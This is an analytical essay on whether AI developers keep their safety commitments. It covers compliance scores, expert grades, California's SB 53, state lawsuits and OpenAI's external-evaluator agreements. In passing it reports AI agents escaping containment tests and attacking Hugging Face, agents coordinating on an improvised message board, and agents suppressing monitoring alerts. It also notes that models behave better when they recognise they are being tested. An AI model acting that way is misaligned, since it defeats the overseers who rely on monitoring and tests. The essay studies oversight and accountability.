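Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had signed the eight commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Their 30 indicators follow the commitments' wording. One is whether a company includes AI systems in its existing bug bounty programme. For each indicator, a company earned one point if its own public documents contained enough evidence by 31 December 2024, and zero otherwise.

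Two of the four researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and all four discussed the rest until they settled on a score.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

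Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Palantir is among the 11 in the paper's text but has full marks in its detailed table. If the table is right, the average is 23% and ten companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have good security, since it has reason not to reveal its defences to thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure must be possible.

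The best result, 92% for watermarking, is inflated because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

OpenAI ranked first even though its board had dismissed and reinstated Altman only thirteen months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Whatever damage that crisis did, OpenAI still published more evidence of compliance than 15 other companies, nearly all of which had quieter boards. This is hard to reconcile with the view that board turmoil leads directly to broken promises.

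However, its lead over Anthropic was a single point. The two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the study can't reliably separate the top two. The gap between the Frontier Model Forum's members and the rest is much larger, and it probably has more to do with money and staff than with boards, since large AI developers employ people to write safety reports.

The bigger problem is that none of the 30 indicators covers withholding a dangerous model, because the commitments included no promise to do so. Most of the points are for things a company of OpenAI's size can do cheaply, such as reporting a model's capabilities or paying people who find flaws. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would presumably have done anyway to attract customers. A developer could earn nearly every point and still release a model its own testers had warned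 about.

Wang and colleagues also left out leaks and press reports. This made the scoring fairer, because every company could control the evidence about itself. But it excluded most of what is known about OpenAI's failures, including the exit agreements and the missing computing power, which journalists and former employees made public. The researchers also gave a company credit even when its conduct elsewhere suggested the opposite. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

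One indicator, whether a company had empowered its trust and safety teams, comes close to measuring internal governance. To pass, a company had to name such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or real authority. OpenAI failed in the year it closed two of its safety teams, but 13 other companies, including Anthropic, also failed. Only Google and Inflection passed. Because almost every company failed, the indicator can't show whether better-governed companies keep more promises.

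### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including company documents, news reports and outside test results. The institute also sent each company a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas.

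Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The panel's grades for governance can be compared with its grades in two areas that are closer to what companies do. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company has run on its current models. "Current harms" covers how its models perform on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, serious incidents and military use.

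| Company | Governance and accountability | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- |
| Z.ai | F | F | C- |
| xAI | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better governance grades mostly have better conduct grades too. Converting the letters to the institute's grade points gives a correlation of about 0.77, out of a maximum of 1, between grades for governance and current harms. Although it is weaker than it looks, this is the best numerical support for the sceptics' view that governance matters.

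Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, and the fourth is about the company's legal structure and mandate. None measures whether directors get accurate information or have ever stopped a release. Anthropic's B may therefore reflect its whistleblowing policy as much as its Long-Term Benefit Trust, since only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies.

The same panel also graded governance and conduct, and it had the evidence for every area when it did so. A reviewer who already thought well of Anthropic may therefore have graded it generously in both. Outsiders can't check for this, because reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Companies that publish little are likely to do badly in every area, because reviewers have little to credit. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish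 poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official company reports are true.

The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that advocates regulating AI, and David Krueger, who called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Such panelists know the subject well, and strict graders can still rank companies correctly, but their strictness matters more if someone reads a C as proof that a company breaks its promises. Two other indicators reward a company for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could refuse to do either without breaking a promise, though these indicators affect the grade for information sharing and not the grades in the table.

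The reviewers compared companies with a standard of good practice, so a low grade isn't the same as a broken promise. A developer that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without having broken its word. The institute blurred this distinction when it announced the previous edition under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), although the grades covered safety practices in general.

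The reviewers' comments contain the most useful evidence about promises. They found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company. If they are right, these companies' practice is decoupled from one of the policies that should help overseers learn when other rules are broken.

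The index's grades can also be roughly compared over time, because 35 of its 37 indicators come from the previous edition. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Meta rose from D to D+, xAI fell from D to F and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. OpenAI's fall may mean very little, because its score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+, and the report still lists the grade as C+ in one sentence.

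The change in the pause pledges is clearer. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. These four companies had the best governance grades, so good governance, at least as the panel measured it, did not stop them from backing away from the promise that would have required the greatest sacrifice.

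All of this evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure of its own models' break-ins. The panel gave both companies a C+ for risk assessment without knowing that their agents had escaped, or would soon escape, from tests meant to contain them.

Neither the index nor the White House study tracked the same list of promises from year to year. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped produce, found that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks were still limited. Scoring Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators again each December would be an easy start, although it would still miss cases where keeping a promise requires a company to sacrifice something.

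### Tracking individual policies

The Midas Project comes closer to tracking promises over time. Its Watchtower dashboard records changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Identifying a violation usually requires more interpretation than identifying a change.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, for example, it rated the model High for hacking ability. Gallagher says OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act by themselves for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to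 measure. Outside critics Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear.

The Midas Project identified this dispute by closely reading OpenAI's own documents, without a leak. But OpenAI could dismiss the critics' interpretation and release the model because no independent body had to settle the question first.

In February 2025, when the Seoul commitments came due, The Midas Project (2025) also checked all sixteen original signatories. It reported that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. This test is demanding, because Meta failed it despite publishing a framework on time. A simpler test is whether a company has published a framework at all. In December 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had, including ten of the original signatories. The six signatories missing from the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology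 Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu.

Ten months after the deadline, six of the original signatories, more than a third, apparently had not kept one of the easiest promises in the field to keep. Two of them, IBM and Samsung, are long-established companies not known for boardroom fights over AI. Some of the six may have decided that they had nothing to write about because they weren't building frontier models. That would be a reasonable excuse for not publishing a long framework, but each of them had signed the pledge.

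The Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules and looks for violations, so its record can't show what share of promises companies keep. Its method also has the opposite bias to the scoring studies. A developer that publishes a lot earns points from Wang and colleagues and the institute's panel, but gives the Midas Project more text to compare with its conduct. This may explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the rankings but also account for most of the best-documented failures.

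### A safety programme without sanctions

None of these studies has an independent measure of how dangerous a company's conduct is. Researchers who studied the American chemical industry had something close to one. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public grew more hostile to the industry, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s. Members had to adopt its codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. At first, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members that ignored the codes.

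Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required large plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. King and Lenox used these reports to follow more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996, comparing members with other chemical companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for a plant's size and type of business, so a large plant wasn't rated a worse polluter merely because it produced more.

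King and Lenox found that companies which polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members did not clean up faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from a programme's good reputation without doing what it requires.

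The earlier example assumed that good and bad developers were equally likely to publish a promise. If worse performers are more likely to join a voluntary program, as in the chemical industry, joining should slightly lower an observer's confidence in a company. That probably doesn't apply to AI, because nearly all the leading American developers signed the White House and Seoul commitments, whatever their standards.

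The finding that a programme without sanctions changed little applies better to AI. The White House and Seoul commitments also lacked outside inspections and penalties, and AI companies have the same reason to want a good reputation with little effort. But King and Lenox measured routine pollution, while the most important AI promises are about rare disasters. A developer that fears a disaster might take its promise more seriously than a factory takes its yearly emissions. King and Lenox also didn't compare well-governed companies with badly governed ones, so their study is evidence about promises without enforcement but not direct evidence about boards.

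### A safety programme with inspectors

The companies that ran American nuclear plants went much further. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), mainly by interviewing people in the industry and following how it dealt with particular plants. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them.

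The institute regularly sent teams that included experienced staff from other operators to inspect every plant. It graded each plant and shared the grades with the chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant had to face his peers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could shut a plant down, backed the institute. Rees concluded that the industry had become considerably safer and that the institute deserved much of the credit, but that its influence depended partly on the regulator's power.

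The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the two worked together. The institute had criticised the plant for years, but its managers had not fixed the problems. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left.

This case is the closest parallel in these studies to the problem at OpenAI. Peach Bottom's owner had a board that could dismiss the managers, but the directors had not made them act on years of warnings. Outside inspectors gave the directors an independent account, and the closure made it costly to ignore. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had neither outside inspectors nor a closure to help them.

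Rees's evidence is less rigorous than King and Lenox's. He studied one institution that seemed to have succeeded, and he had no comparison group of similar plants without inspectors. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped the institute. Most nuclear operators were local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by showing other operators how they ran a plant. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let each other's engineers see an unreleased model. Nuclear inspectors knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, whereas Toner described making AI models as closer to alchemy than chemistry.

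AI developers may also fear one another's accidents less than the nuclear operators did. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training, but no regulator made its rivals pause theirs. As long as one developer's disaster can give the others a few months' lead, they have less reason to inspect one another than the nuclear operators had.

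## Why might promises still matter when governance is weak?

A published promise can constrain an AI developer through people its board doesn't control. Employees, journalists and investors can compare the company's conduct with the promise, and a government can treat it as a legal duty. A developer can also promise to give outsiders access, so that the public doesn't have to rely on the developer's own account. These checks matter because no developer's board is known to have permanently stopped a determined chief executive, and AI developers have no inspectors comparable to those at America's nuclear plants. The plants' owners took their inspectors seriously partly because a regulator backed them.

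### A standard that other people can use

When Jan Leike complained that his team lacked compute, journalists could compare his complaint with OpenAI's public promise of a fifth of its compute. Altman reaffirmed the pledge in the summer of 2024, and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* described it as at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures.

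The renewed pledge covered "safety measures," a far broader category than the research OpenAI had named in 2023, and one that might include chatbot filters. Still, Altman could have quietly dropped the pledge. Instead he renewed it after a former employee accused the company of breaking it, which he could not have done if OpenAI had never named a figure.

Investors can use a promise too, even if they don't care about safety for its own sake. They can sue over a false prospectus, which already gives Anthropic a reason to be careful about what it tells them, and OpenAI will have the same reason if it lists in 2027.

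One objection is that nobody can apply the standard a promise sets without knowing what the company did. Leike knew how much compute his team had received, but few people outside OpenAI did. If he had kept quiet, OpenAI would have appeared to be keeping its pledge.

### Can insiders speak?

In June 2024, a few weeks after the reports about OpenAI's exit agreements, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

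The signatories asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks and to tolerate open criticism from staff. They also wanted an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after those channels had failed.

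OpenAI had already begun to remove the exit terms. According to The Decoder, Altman said he wanted staff to be able to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so". But removing a penalty for criticism doesn't protect people who disclose confidential facts. The letter's signatories explained that existing law didn't provide enough protection either, because ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. For example, an employee who revealed that her company had skipped a voluntary safety test might have had no protection.

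California partly closed this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a breach can now be illegal, and an employee who reports a breach is reporting a violation of law. SB 53 also protects staff responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate.

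Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2022, when one of them heard about the GPT-4 test in India in conversation after a meeting. Requiring by law that reports reach the board gives directors a second source of information that managers can't easily filter.

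The channel still depends on someone recognising a problem and deciding to report it. OpenAI employees saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026, months after the law took effect, and the company's account suggests they didn't understand what it meant. Quarterly reports are also too slow for an attack that began about two weeks after the June alert.

SB 53's own protections also don't cover an employee who goes to a newspaper, so the letter's last request remains largely unmet in California. This mechanism depends most on that request, because a prosecutor may take months to act on a confidential report and the public may never learn of it.

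Recent dismissals may also discourage people from speaking. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He did not claim to know whether the firings were justified, but thought they could have a chilling effect. Companies need to protect secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can share too much. But colleagues can't easily tell how much sharing is allowed, so the cautious ones will probably share much less than they could.

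### When is a broken promise deceptive?

Consumer law offers a way to hold a company to its promises without its consent. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under a 1983 policy statement, the FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

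If a developer says "We care deeply about safety", the statement is too vague to mislead a reasonable person about any fact, and lawyers call such talk puffery. "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" is a factual claim, which is false if the company skipped the test. "We will test every future model" is harder to judge, because a company that means it and later changes its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. But a company that keeps the sentence on its website after it has stopped testing probably has.

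Materiality may be the bigger obstacle for safety promises. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may not care how the developer isolates its experimental models, but a hospital that connects the same model to its records might care a great deal. The FTC normally presumes that explicit claims are material, but companies can try to rebut that presumption, and it is of little use for promises that few customers have read.

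The FTC has already used this process against broken privacy promises. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its conduct. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception under this law, so a first case about AI safety promises would more likely end in an order than in a huge penalty. The order would still matter because the company couldn't rewrite it the way it can rewrite its own policy.

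On 14 October 2026 the FTC served civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. It asked for documents about their safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, as part of a wider investigation into whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. A demand for documents isn't an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing to pursue. But it can get records that a journalist couldn't, without waiting for an insider to risk disclosing them.

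California Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 goes further by treating OpenAI's safety assurances as part of the wrongdoing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. These statements are easier to challenge than most promises because they describe what OpenAI said it was already doing. OpenAI has admitted that its monitoring of models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. It could argue that it monitored most other work, and that "robust" never meant "complete".

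According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents of losing control of its agents but publicly disclosed only 27. If both counts use the same definition, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents. The definitions may differ, though, since a company could reasonably leave trivial cases out of a public list.

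Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $7,500 if the court counted three misleading statements, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million people whom those statements misled.

Other states' cases fit consumer law more easily because they concern the product people use. Florida is suing OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Deception law seems better suited to harms that customers suffer themselves than to a danger that might one day kill people who never used the product.

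### How California makes a framework binding

Enforcement of SB 53 does not depend on what consumers care about. The law applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

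The law lets developers write their own safety rules. Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that this is a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. It also means that a developer's legal duties are only as specific as the framework it writes.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. The fine itself would therefore not deter OpenAI, but a public finding that it had broken a safety law could hurt its standing with customers, investors and other regulators.

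### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that critics thought its Preparedness Framework required. The Midas Project said this broke the law, which was the first prominent accusation under SB 53. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied.

The accusation depends on three claims. The first is that the Preparedness Framework is the document SB 53 made binding, which is plausible because OpenAI didn't publish a separate one for regulators until May. The second is that the framework requires protection against a model's own misbehaviour once the model reaches High hacking ability, the rating OpenAI had given this model. The third is that the protection OpenAI provided fell short, and OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it might appear to.

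OpenAI's defence is that the rule was ambiguous and was meant only for models that can work by themselves for long periods. But the company had no robust way to measure that ability, so it couldn't show convincingly that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. If a model is assumed to lack an ability until a test shows otherwise, a developer can avoid a safeguard by never building the test.

OpenAI may be right about what its staff meant. But in contract disputes, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, because that party could have written it more clearly. Courts also tend to be wary, however, of penalising anyone under an unclear rule. Nobody knows which approach would prevail when the company wrote the unclear rule for itself.

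No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the accusation. The issue could still come up, because the California Department of Justice says it is monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. The title page of Bonta's lawsuit cites unfair competition and nuisance law rather than SB 53. That choice may reflect how useful the new statute is to a prosecutor, but unfair competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so it can overlap with SB 53.

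The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific rule and then published a report that critics could compare with it.

### Does enforcement shrink the promise?

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI models. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force as a voluntary policy. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two and found the legal document narrower in these respects:

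| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the Critical level | OpenAI must stop further development until it has specified safeguards | No such rule |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties to test models and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The Safety Advisory Group | It assesses threats, thresholds and whether safeguards are sufficient | No such responsibility |
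| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

Not For Private Gain campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring and may interpret the differences uncharitably, but it gives section numbers, so anyone can check them. The missing rule about Critical models would have applied to Astra within months. The gap on internal models matters too, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use, so regulators could ask whether OpenAI's document adequately covers that risk.

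Anthropic had done much the same before the law took effect, by submitting a thinner document than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of the most safety-minded developers responded to legal enforcement by separating their broader promises from those the state can punish them for breaking. A careful lawyer would probably advise this even if the company intended to keep both sets of promises, because an ambitious promise that might fail for innocent reasons is risky to make once failure brings a lawsuit.

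Enforcement can also discourage companies from being candid. Bonta's complaint relied partly on OpenAI's own reports, according to the Associated Press. One described agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts, and another found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Prosecutors are right to use such evidence, but a rival that never looked for these problems, or never published its findings, would have given them less evidence to use.

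However, splitting the documents doesn't completely free OpenAI from its stronger, voluntary promises. Breaking them is no longer punishable under SB 53, but the law bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have followed its voluntary framework, knowing it hadn't, could therefore still be penalized.

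So enforcement probably leads companies to promise the public less, but makes them somewhat more likely to keep those promises. A minimum standard would limit how much less they could promise, because their commitments couldn't fall below it. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where companies must follow rules that an independent body writes under the supervision of a federal regulator. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that OpenAI wrote to California's governor after the Hugging Face attack, asking for stricter rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The campaign points out that OpenAI's reforms remain voluntary in the meantime.

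### Promising to let outsiders look

A developer can avoid some arguments about its honesty by letting outsiders check its claims. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. Until recently, these assessments mostly tested finished models shortly before release.

That kind of test couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a model is used only inside the company, and that many risks depend as much on procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use, as on the model. An evaluator who receives a finished model can't see any of this. Models can also recognise that they are being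 tested, and may then behave better than usual. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasoning is sound.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. These promises were unusually useful because they gave critics a definite standard for judging the access evaluators actually get. Employees can typically search a company's code, read internal discussions and ask colleagues questions.

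OpenAI had already tried external evaluation on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had company escorts and used OpenAI's devices, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed these in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

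### What OpenAI signed

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with models, periods and questions agreed beforehand |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | One training run at first, with the monitoring study still under discussion |
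| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are good enough | Six weeks and a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside scrutiny of OpenAI is increasing. If all six people from Apollo Research work full time, they will spend about 100 working weeks at OpenAI, compared with six weeks in the summer pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the arrangement. METR can decide for itself what to look for within the training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take payment from OpenAI.

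But this access isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Its staff can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the people Transluce sends. Apollo Research may speak only with employees OpenAI has selected, as Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports, and OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. thezvi adds that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

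An evaluator with an employee's access in late May might have seen colleagues discussing the agents' message board and asked why nobody had stopped it. Under the November terms, the evaluator could easily miss that discussion because it would fall outside the agreed models and questions. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one it got, and OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote.

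The rules on publishing are better than in the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the removals affected its conclusions. It needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything it learns from an employee and cannot establish independently, but it may disclose a refusal. Transluce will disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way to learn about.

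Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so its tone should be read with caution, but the terms it cites match the assessors' own descriptions. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says he watched outside assessors bargain for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why the assessors had to bargain for access Altman had already promised, and nobody had a good answer.

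OpenAI has a fair reason for some of the restrictions. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, and an outsider who works at several laboratories in a year is a bigger risk than an employee who stays at one. Technology may eventually help with part of this problem. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions, so it can't prepare its model for them. Such methods protect a particular test but wouldn't help an evaluator investigate how a company is run.

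Access is also of little use without enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Six weeks is much better than six days, but still short for people who must first learn how another company's systems work.

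thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For anyone interested in whether OpenAI keeps its word, this is the biggest omission. Transluce hopes to come closer to checking this in early 2027, with a study of about eight weeks that would include how test results affect decisions to release a model, but the details aren't final. If an evaluator finds something awkward, OpenAI can decline to arrange the next visit without having to dismiss them.

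The pilots also involve OpenAI's board. Transluce can take disputes to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. If the committee acts on them, this may be one of the most valuable terms, because the committee has no known investigators of its own and otherwise hears mostly from managers.

It is unclear how far Anthropic has fulfilled its own pledge. Amodei's record of voluntary delays is some reason to expect that he meant it, but it isn't evidence that an evaluator has worked there with an employee's access. Anthropic should be judged as OpenAI has been, by who the assessors are, what they can see and what they may publish.

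### From a voluntary accord to compulsory audits

OpenAI said its agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It didn't present them as fulfilling Altman's pledge. thezvi thinks the pilots may well satisfy the accord, but he worries that OpenAI is replacing a strong promise with a weaker one. He hopes the pilots are a step towards the original.

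President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed an accord on 29 September that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies joined voluntarily and nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. A board committee is a questionable remedy if the worry is that boards are weak.

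Yet the accord seems to have had some effect. Seven weeks later, OpenAI cited it when granting access to four assessors. OpenAI might have granted access anyway, because of Altman's pledge and the pressure that followed the Hugging Face attack, so the accord's contribution is hard to isolate. The accord may also have lowered the standard, since "independent assessment" is easier to satisfy than "employee-level access".

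Illinois will require audits from 2028. The main advantage of a legal duty is that a developer can't cancel an audit after a bad year or put it off until attention moves elsewhere. But the requirement won't apply for more than a year, and frontier developers often release several models in that time.

Compulsory audits could still be shallow. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, has proposed four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest involves limited checks over a short period, and the highest would be continuous and strict enough to detect a developer trying to deceive the auditor. The institute argues, in a framework summarised by MINT, that credible audits need deep access.

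Audits also need a demanding standard to check against. Gallagher warns that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its thin legal framework, because it wrote that document to be easy to satisfy. An audit against the older Responsible Scaling Policy would have been much more informative, but Anthropic was free to remove that policy's pledge to pause. Audits could therefore make developers follow their rules more faithfully, but also give them another reason to write undemanding ones.

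### What the promise itself has to contain

Journalists, prosecutors and evaluators all need to know what the company said it would do. Prosecutors, more than the others, need the promise to name a specific act, because vague assurances count as puffery and ambiguous rules leave room for the defence OpenAI used for GPT-5.3-Codex. Journalists and employees need the promise to include a date, because without one the company can always say the work is still under way.

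The hardest part is supplying evidence that a company kept its promise. An evaluator can collect evidence from inside the company and a regulator can demand it, but everyone else depends on what the company publishes or what an employee risks revealing. A promise about an internal test is weak if the only proof is the company's statement that it ran the test.

The restructuring agreements set a one-year deadline for appointing a second Foundation-only director, a modest example of a promise that worked. Anyone could read the list of directors, so even a hostile campaign had to accept that Paul Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

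Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators named a fairly specific act but apparently no date, and outsiders can judge it only because the assessors insisted on describing their terms. He could have promised that METR would choose two people by 1 January 2027, that they would have the same access to code and internal messages as a research engineer for at least a year, and that METR could publish a list of everything OpenAI refused to show them. OpenAI's managers could still break that promise, and its directors might let them, but METR would know the next day if they had missed the deadline.
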